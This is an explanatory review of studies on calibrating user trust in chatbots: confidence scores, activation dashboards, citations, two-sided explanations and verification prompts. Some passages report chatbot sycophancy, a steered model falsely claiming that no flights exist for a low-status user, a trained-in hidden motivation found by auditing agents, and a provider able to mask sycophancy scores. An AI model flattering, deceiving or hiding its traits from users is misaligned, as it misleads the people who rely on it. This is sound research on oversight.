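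Their logic puzzle shows how agreement can mislead. Clarissa has an elder brother, because she has a brother and is the youngest in her family, while Keira is the oldest in her family and so can't have one. But of the ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. Software that counted these opening claims would report 80% confidence in the wrong answer.

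Someone who read the answers could do better, because several of those that begin with Keira then say that her brother must be younger, and two of them end by naming Clarissa. A single percentage would not show these contradictions. But reading ten answers takes much longer than glancing at a percentage, and the researchers chose a setting that made the answers vary noticeably. More uniform answers would contain fewer contradictions.

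### Accuracy, location or wording

How well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones probably matters most. The code study is the best evidence, because it changed which tokens were highlighted but kept the highlights' appearance the same. A similar test for chatbots would show some people real confidence scores and others the same scores shuffled between answers. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from general caution rather than from the information in the scores.

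The wording of an uncertainty message can greatly affect how often people accept answers, but whether it helps depends on which answers it appears on. An "I'm not sure" that persuades people to reject a correct answer does harm. The evidence on where to display uncertainty is even weaker, because none of the experiments covered here compared the same scores displayed in different places.

An accurate score is not enough if people don't understand it, as the bar in the medical experiment suggests, or if they can't find a better answer. With present methods, people who rejected every doubtful answer would also lose many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. If it withheld its least certain answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong, it would discard more than half of its correct answers. A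 user who rejected answers by the same rule would lose just as many, so a low score is more useful as a reason to check an answer than to reject it.

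## Displays of the model's internal state

A score based on token probabilities reflects only the end of the model's computation. Earlier activations might reveal things that the answer and its probability don't, such as whether the model is flattering the user. Researchers have begun to turn these activations into charts and labels for ordinary users. In the three studies described here, people liked such displays, and in the largest study their ratings of a chatbot moved closer to the scores on its chart. It is less clear that they understood the chatbot better, and none of the studies tested whether people caught more wrong answers.

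### How flattery becomes a number

A model's activations at one point in a text are a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat the list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, and there is growing evidence that models represent many traits as directions in this space. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used this idea to measure six traits, including sycophancy, which means flattering users or telling them what they want to hear. They found the direction for each trait in four steps:

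1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. For sycophancy, one prompt in each pair called for flattery and the other for honesty.
2. They ran every question with every prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and recorded its activations.
3. They had another model check the responses, and discarded those that didn't show the intended trait.
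4. They averaged the activations of the flattering responses and of the honest ones, then subtracted the honest average from the flattering average. The result is the direction *v*.

A new activation *a* then gets the score

score = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|².

Multiplying each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results gives *a* · *v*. Similarly, |*v*|² is *v* · *v*.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for honest ones. Then *v* is (4, 2), and |*v*|² is 16 + 4, or 20. A new activation of (2, 1) scores (8 + 2) / 20, or 0.5. An activation of (1, 3) scores (4 + 6) / 20, also 0.5. These two different activations get the same score because it measures only how far each one extends in the direction of *v*.

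The example also shows a possible problem with the zero point. The honest average, (1, 1), scores (4 + 2) / 20, or 0.3. The researchers' chart labels any score above zero "sycophantic" and any score below zero "honest", so it would label a typical honest response in this example mildly sycophantic. The formula allows this problem, though the real directions may not have it.

The researchers score the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts to reply. This lets the chart update quickly, but the score describes the model's state before the reply, not the reply itself. The researchers then rescale each trait's scores to run from −1 to 1, using the most extreme scores from simulated conversations as the limits.

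### A dashboard of what the chatbot infers about its user

Researchers can also find a direction by training a linear probe. They collect activations with known labels, such as those from conversations with male and female users. Training then gives each number in the activations a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. The probe converts this sum into a probability.

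In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open-weight model, and thousands of conversations in which language models played different kinds of user. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the conversations not used in training.

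A probe can detect information in the activations that doesn't affect the model's answers. The researchers therefore pushed the activations in the direction each probe found and checked whether the answers changed. They asked 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which kind of user for 80% to 93% of them. A second set of probes, trained specifically to change the model's behaviour, did better. In one case, the chatbot suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it claimed there weren't any.

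Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then tried the system. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat, a chat with a dashboard of the four attributes, and a chat with a dashboard that also let them change the attributes. After six turns, the dashboard matched people's own descriptions of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%), though with so few people, a few unusual conversations could account for the gap.

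These percentages measure how well the chatbot guessed, not how accurately the dashboard showed its guesses. For example, the dashboard classed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the dashboard was probably showing the chatbot's mistaken guess accurately. The researchers saw this several times.

Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate. The dashboard also gave people reasons to trust the chatbot less. One participant asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to 8 days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it felt like "an extra filter". A chatbot's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so people may have read too much into some of these differences, but the separate test with 30 questions per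 attribute suggests that many of the differences were real.

Participants strongly wanted to see the dashboard (6.11 out of 7), although five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them. The researchers built the system to gather reactions and ideas for better designs. They didn't measure whether the dashboard improved decisions, and the advice people asked for had no single correct answer.

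### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display of a chatbot's own traits, whereas the dashboard showed what a chatbot inferred about its user. Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show eight traits, each with an opposite, such as empathetic and unempathetic. About half then saw a chart of scores computed from the activations of a small Llama model, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had 10 minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

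People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. They made these predictions before anyone had seen a chart, so the display could not have affected them.

"Misjudged" may also be too strong a word. For every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to have chatbots that scored higher. They made their predictions on a coarse scale from 0 to 10, running from one trait to its opposite, and the researchers acknowledge that converting these ratings may have made them look more extreme than people intended. Some of the scores also tracked their traits only weakly. When the researchers tested the scores with prompts written to produce a trait at five levels, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation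 in the scores for five traits, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

The chart made little difference to what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't. The two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits, and those who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Even so, people rated the chart as very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to see it again (6.05).

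People who saw the chart also trusted their chatbot more at the end than those who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7). This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the display increased trust. The group with the chart started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it didn't differ significantly between the groups. The final trust rating was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to show a significant difference, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it isn't obviously a benefit, because the people who trusted their chatbots more were no better at designing them.

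### A chart that updates during the conversation

The same three researchers ran a larger study in 2026, with 246 people and the six traits from the slightly bigger Llama model described above. A chart computed once from the system prompt can go out of date as the conversation continues, so they also tested one that updates after every message.

Each person took part in two sessions with different chatbots, an ordinary assistant and a bolder one that was willing to play any character. In each session, they read the system prompt, rated the chatbot on the six traits from −10 to 10, chatted freely for 10 minutes and rated it again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned people at random to three conditions:

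| Condition | What people saw beside the chat | People |
|---|---|---|
| No display | Definitions of the six traits | 81 |
| Static chart | Scores computed from the system prompt alone | 85 |
| Updating chart | Scores recalculated after every message, a history of any chosen trait, and a marker for the trait that had just changed most | 80 |

The researchers converted people's ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error:

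error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²).

The main analysis compared ratings made after the chat with the average score over the whole conversation. Someone who was off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5. In the first session, the mean error was 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing chatbot.

In the second session, people who saw either chart made smaller errors than people who saw no chart (*d* = −0.36, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). Errors were also smaller with the updating chart than with the static one (*d* = −0.32). The charts helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

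These effects are modest. The results from the first session imply that the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the spread was similar in the second session, the charts reduced the error by about 0.06, or just over half a point on the scale from −10 to 10. The paper also gives 0.33 as the average error of people with charts, but that doesn't fit the other results, because it would mean the charts had roughly halved the error.

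The advantage of the updating chart is less certain than the effect of having any chart. It appeared when the researchers compared ratings with the average score, but not when they used the first or last score. They say they expected this because the task asked people to take the whole conversation into account. But the instruction was only to rate each trait "now that you've observed the conversation", and the researchers did not preregister their predictions. The updating version also added a history panel and several visual cues, so the study can't show which feature mattered.

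During the study, people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour (a rise of 0.41 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (a rise of 0.27). People with charts showed no significant increase in confidence. The researchers suggest that the charts limited overconfidence by reminding people of what they couldn't predict. This is plausible, but a significant rise in only one group doesn't show that the two groups differed, and the paper reports no direct comparison.

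### Understanding the chatbot or reading the chart

The biggest problem with the main result is that the researchers measured people's errors against the same activation scores that the charts displayed. If a thermometer always reads three degrees too high, people who can see it will guess closer to its readings than people who can't, but their guesses may be no closer to the actual temperature.

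The set-up made it easy for people to copy their ratings from the chart. The chart was next to the form when they rated the chatbot before the chat, which is also when the charts had their largest effect (*d* = −0.49). The researchers treat that comparison mainly as a check that people could read the chart. After the chat, people rated the chatbot inside the chat interface, so the chart may still have been on the screen.

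Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't have just read off the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single turn. This is a fair point about the static chart, which showed only the starting scores. But the history panel in the updating version showed a trait's score at every turn, so people could estimate the average by eye, which takes more effort than copying one number but is still a way of reading the chart. One of the most accurate participants described comparing the percentages throughout the conversation and noting which questions "made them swing the most".

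Another participant had the updating chart while talking to the role-playing chatbot but ignored the chart. The participant asked for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. The researchers count this as the largest possible miss and describe the replies as supportive only on the surface.

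The participant may have been right. The researchers found the direction for empathy by contrasting compassionate responses with responses to prompts that called for "detachment, focusing only on facts". A friendly reply full of practical tips might fall on the factual side, even though most people would call it kind. The zero point could also be off, as in the two-number example, in which case a slightly negative score might not mean "unempathetic". The words of a reply are good evidence of whether it is kind.

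The score might still reveal something that the chatbot's reply doesn't. Karny and colleagues give the example of a model that is set to go along with a user's bias at the expense of the facts, though its reply doesn't show this. The study didn't test whether a low empathy score predicts that the chatbot will later treat people coldly, but if it does, the participant missed a useful warning.

In a third case, a person with the static chart saw a slightly positive empathy score (0.08) but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The updated scores, which this person never saw, had dropped to an average of −0.51 after the conversation turned to personal finance. That drop matches the person's impression, so the score does seem to pick up something that people notice. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate different ways of using the charts, so the cases don't show which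 pattern is more common.

In the first session, people's ratings after chatting with the chatbot for 10 minutes were further from the scores than their guesses beforehand (0.63 compared with 0.57 for the assistant, measured against the starting scores). The researchers conclude that people can't work out a model's underlying behaviour from its replies. Another possibility is that the scores measure something other than what people mean by words like "empathetic", which would explain why seeing more replies moved people's ratings away from the scores.

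### What the validation shows

To check their scores, the researchers had Claude write 100 system prompts for each of the six traits, at ten levels of intensity. The intended level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for every trait. Three people then rated a sample of 60 prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point out of ten on average.

This shows that the scores rise and fall with the instructions a chatbot receives. It doesn't show that zero is neutral, because scores can follow the intended levels closely and still all be too high or too low. That would affect the main result, because the error depends on the exact difference between a rating and a score. The three people rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies, and one of them was an author of the paper.

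In a second check, messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score, but by very different amounts for different traits. With the ordinary assistant, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A user watching for sycophancy might therefore see very little change.

Independent readers could settle part of the question by rating the replies in the recorded conversations without seeing any scores. If people with charts came closer to those ratings too, they would have learned something about the chatbot's behaviour. Researchers could also take the chart away and test whether people who had used it judged a new conversation better. In this study the session without a chart always came first, so the results can't show whether any learning lasted.

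The results may not carry over to the assistants most people use. The directions apply only to one model with eight billion parameters, which the researchers chose partly because it was fast enough for a responsive chat. Computing the scores requires access to a model's activations, so users of a closed model would have to rely on the company that runs it for them. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could make a chatbot look safer by lowering the sycophancy shown on the chart, and users could not tell.

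### Turning activations into sentences

Scores for a fixed list of traits can't reveal anything that isn't on the list. A newer method, explained in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations in ordinary sentences instead. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

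*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that reconstructions made from the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In one test, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into an activation and used this to alter the model's state. The model then switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is evidence that the description had identified something the model was using.

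The descriptions can also be wrong. One included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that wasn't in the text it was supposedly from. A reader can easily catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of a description is usually right even when the details are false, so they look for themes that recur and then try to confirm them by other methods. An ordinary user who saw one fluent sentence about what a chatbot was "thinking" would be unlikely to do this.

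So far, the main users are researchers and AI agents that look for hidden problems in models. In one test, agents had to find the secret motivation that Anthropic had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. The method takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

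Interest in such tools is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to safety work that can produce results sooner. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The December statement describes translating activations into text as tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

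### The missing test on wrong answers

A display could help with a question like the one about shingles if it showed that the model was guessing. According to Karny and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers have found directions in activations that seem to represent whether a statement is true. They could turn such a direction into a label like "guessing: high". But the closest thing to such a label in the three studies was the 2025 experiment's hallucination score. That score had the weakest validation of all the traits, and the 2026 study didn't include it.

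One participant in the 2025 experiment had told the chatbot to be truthful, but noticed that the chart showed honesty as a low priority. "Then the bot presented false information," the participant wrote. The anecdote is suggestive, but it's impossible to say whether the warning was useful without knowing how often the chart showed the same thing for chatbots that went on to tell the truth.

A sycophancy score might be useful when users reveal what they believe. If someone says that their nurse considers shingles contagious, a high score could indicate that the model answered "yes" to please them. But if they only ask whether shingles is contagious, the model may repeat a popular misconception without any flattery, and a low score could make them trust the wrong answer more.

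Researchers could test such labels the same way as confidence scores, by comparing real labels with shuffled ones. Useful labels would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, especially if they could look things up.

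## Sources, counterarguments and prompts to check

Some designs are meant to make people examine an answer before they accept it, for example by showing counterarguments, linking to sources or making people wait. Any of these could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or could just make them accept fewer answers, as the randomly placed hedges did.

### Reasons for and against an answer

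Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether it helps to give people reasons an answer might be wrong as well as reasons it might be right. The problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who had studied some science but probably couldn't solve them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

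| Shown to participants | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | Correct judgments | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided reasons | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% | 43.6% |
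| Two-sided reasons | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided reasons made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations mainly persuaded them. People who saw the reasoning trace judged just as many answers correctly as people who saw two-sided reasons. The summary also led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the researchers say only two-sided reasons did this. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lower with every kind of explanation than without one, not only with two-sided reasons, as they claim.

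People made the same share of correct judgments with the trace as with the two-sided reasons. The trace made them accept more correct answers, while the two-sided reasons made them accept fewer wrong ones. The shares were equal only because the AI was wrong half the time. If it were right 95% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 74% correct judgments with the trace and 67% with two-sided reasons.

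All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. The percentages suggest that people accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 45 of 96 when they saw two-sided reasons. (Ninety-six judgments would mean 24 people in each of these groups, not 25.) Even if every judgment were independent, this 7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The margin for the difference in discrimination would be about 20 points, more than the 15-point gap between the best explanations and the answer alone. The rise in acceptance of correct answers with the trace might just pass a conventional significance test, but each person made eight judgments, so the real margins are probably wider. The study would have needed at least 180 people per condition to reliably detect a 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

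An example from the paper shows a weakness in the two-sided reasons. R1 had solved an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer were that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that a slip in a later step would lead to a different option, but R1 had made neither mistake. The researchers' prompt asked for reasons against every answer, including correct ones. Two-sided reasons can help readers only if those against a wrong answer point to a real flaw and readers can recognise it. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's top two answers made people more cautious but not significantly more accurate.

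Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided reasons but only 56.5% of the traces. This is odd because a different model wrote the one-sided reasons after R1 had answered, so those reasons couldn't describe how R1 worked.

Confusing reasoning traces from R1 may have helped people judge its answers. People accepted 36% of the answers when they found the trace unhelpful and 87% when they found it helpful, but more of their judgments were correct when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). R1's traces may have been more confusing on problems it was less likely to solve.

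### Links that people rarely check

Sources could make an answer easier to verify, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues they helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But they could also make any answer look more respectable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers attached either the top results from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer or random links from other people's questions, so the citations weren't the chatbot's actual sources.

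On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is thin for Ding and colleagues' claim that even random citations increased trust. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points to trust and making them random subtracted 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. This could easily be due to chance, especially since the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave ten. They also found no significant difference in trust between answers without citations and answers whose random citations people had checked (7.73 against 7.55).

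People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so some of the 193 may have been accidents. People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked, but the study can't show why. They may have checked because they were doubtful, or become doubtful because the web address looked irrelevant. Nobody scored the chatbot's answers for accuracy, so the study can't show whether the extra trust went to correct answers or wrong ones.

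Telling readers that an answer has no source may be more useful than giving them another link. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of answers, one well supported and one weaker. The workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with explanations. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source, or described what the answer had left out. Weaker answers instead came with a warning, for example that the response "has no traceable origin". The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them.

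This is a large improvement, but the warnings came close to telling people which answer to choose. The researchers knew which answers were weaker because they had made them that way, while a real assistant would have to detect the weaker answers itself. Six workers also made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result mostly reflects the views of a few people.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

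A reader given a link to a long document still has to find the relevant sentence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in scientific papers. It marks claims that have no match and shows what the answer left out. The researchers compared it with an ordinary interface where people could click a sentence to see the source passage.

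Twenty-six researchers at NASA used both interfaces to edit drafts written by Google's Gemini. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of these papers against possible criticism.

| | Source passages | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (share of the draft kept, 0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
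| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the AI less when they could see which claims lacked support, but they didn't rewrite more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept relying on the drafts to avoid a demanding task. This is plausible because the participants were unpaid volunteers with about 20 minutes for each draft.

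The measure of reliance may also be a poor one, because it depends on how many words people changed and ignores whether they corrected any mistakes. Replacing one false number could be an important correction but would barely affect the score, and someone could rephrase every sentence without fixing any errors. The experiment therefore can't show whether the lower trust was justified or whether people's final texts were more accurate.

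Trust may also have fallen partly because people found the interface cluttered. Some claims could have appeared unsupported because the software failed to find the matching claim in a paper. In tests, it recovered 62% of the claims in one reference collection and 88% in another.

### Making people think before they accept

Before chatbots became common, researchers had tried to slow people down with "cognitive forcing" features, which interrupt quick acceptance by, for example, adding a delay or requiring an answer before showing the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these features reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But there was a trade-off between performance and how much people trusted and liked the system. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition"), so such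 features may do least for people who are already reluctant to check.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested with 400 participants whether designs of this kind improve discrimination as well as reducing overreliance. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three alternatives:

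- **Disclaimer:** the advice always ended with the same reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlights:** pink and red marked the words that the model had been less sure about.
- **Hidden answer:** the advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported.

The table shows what happened on the logic questions when a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Discrimination here is how much more often people switched to correct advice than to wrong advice.

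| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlights and hidden answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice, but they also seemed to make people ignore correct advice more often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved how often people switched to correct advice relative to how often they switched to wrong advice.

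Surprisingly, the disclaimer worked best, even though it was identical on every answer and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to check the answer against the question. The result may also have been luck, since it was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons and each person answered just two logic questions. None of the three designs made people's final answers significantly more accurate than ordinary advice did.

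The jar task shows how a design can make people accept less AI advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. With ordinary advice, people moved at least slightly toward the AI's estimate in 91% of cases where this would help and 85% of cases where it wouldn't. When they had to do the last calculation themselves, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. The increase in ignored advice was almost the same for good and bad advice, probably because many people skipped the calculation.

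These designs also had drawbacks. In the jar task, hiding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first estimate. Highlights added time too, while the disclaimer added very little. People rated the advice less helpful with all three designs. With highlights, they also considered it less accurate and said it gave them less confidence. The disclaimer is attractive because it barely slows people down, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

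People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they made the right choice. Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may have reduced overreliance.

### Explanations on request

Explanations that appear only on request don't burden people who don't want them. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) compared on-request explanations with automatic ones among 96 people who were analysing data with an AI assistant. On-request explanations reduced the mental effort caused by the way information was presented, and lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance.

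The last step, from felt effort to performance, is less certain than the first because the researchers randomly assigned how people got explanations, but not how much effort they felt. People who found the task easy may have reported less effort and performed better for that reason. The result also doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong output.

People may not ask for an explanation when they most need one. Someone who thinks the "yes" on shingles is obviously right has no reason to open an explanation. The small experiment by Sun and colleagues, where some people had to click to see the AI's reasoning, doesn't settle how much this risk matters.

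### Explanations matched to a person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to show each person the kind of explanation that would counteract their current attitude toward the AI. Participants worked through 30 problems with an AI. For each, they answered alone, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

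These ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore gave people reasons supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was above 8. They tested this with a simulated AI and then with Llama-3.1-8B, which helped people answer school science questions. The Llama test had 30 people in each group, and the analysis covers problems where people initially disagreed with the AI.

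| | Same advice throughout | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This seems to be more than a general change in acceptance, because the sum of overreliance and underreliance across these moments of low and high trust fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Discrimination is 100 minus that sum, so it rose from about 17 to 32 points. In the experiments with the simulated AI, matching explanations to trust generally worked better than showing the same kind every time, possibly because people pay less attention to a counterargument if they always get one.

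The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random but then looked only at moments when trust was low or high. Explanations can change later trust, so the people who reached those moments may have differed between groups. People who were often distrustful also count more heavily in the low-trust results.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In the experiment with supporting reasons, people had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the AI's advice before submitting a final answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without an explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing distrustful people a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help, and the message was misleading because the AI wasn't doing anything extra.

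This design would be difficult to copy in an ordinary chatbot, which has no measure of how much a user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier problems, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and even that required knowing which answers had been correct. The design also deliberately shows people one side of the argument at a time. The researchers warn against using knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them, and a company could use the same method to keep trust high.

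### Who chooses to check

People with a web browser can check answers without a special design. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some still accepted wrong answers, and others rejected correct ones.

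Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and less on the answer. Some people always checked, while others never did. If this holds more widely, general reminders to check might mostly reach people who would have checked anyway.

People who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers didn't assign these sources at random, so the people who asked a second AI may already have been better at finding information. They did randomly assign the chatbot's style, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral, so a friendly tone could make a prompt to check less effective.

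### How users question answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied real conversations and found that people rarely get a source to inspect. Out of 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appeared to mention research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small check, the software that detected these mentions was right about two-thirds of the time. Allowing for this, mentions of an authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

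The true gap is probably smaller because the saved conversations don't always include links that users saw. Perplexity normally shows its sources, but only 0.5% of its saved answers contained a web address. Still, a phrase like "according to official guidance" can sound authoritative without giving the user a source to open.

Biswas and Lin also looked at how users responded to different kinds of answer, distinguishing checking (such as asking for a source) from challenging (such as saying that the answer is wrong). When the assistant suggested verifying something, checking was 23% more common and challenging 24% more common, relative to accepting the answer. When the assistant expressed uncertainty, the increases were only 10% and 4%.

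We can't tell from these figures whether the suggestions caused people to question the answers. Assistants may be more likely to recommend checking when a question is risky or difficult, and users may already be more careful with such questions. People also did more checking and challenging after web addresses appeared, perhaps because sceptical users had already asked for sources. The researchers adjusted for the topic and several other differences, but not for whether each answer was correct.

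The topic and stage of a conversation were slightly better than an answer's features at predicting whether users would accept, check or challenge the answer, though neither was a good predictor. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned at least 71% of those answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%), possibly because people have an obvious reason to go back and say so if their computer still doesn't work, but may not notice a mistake in a letter.
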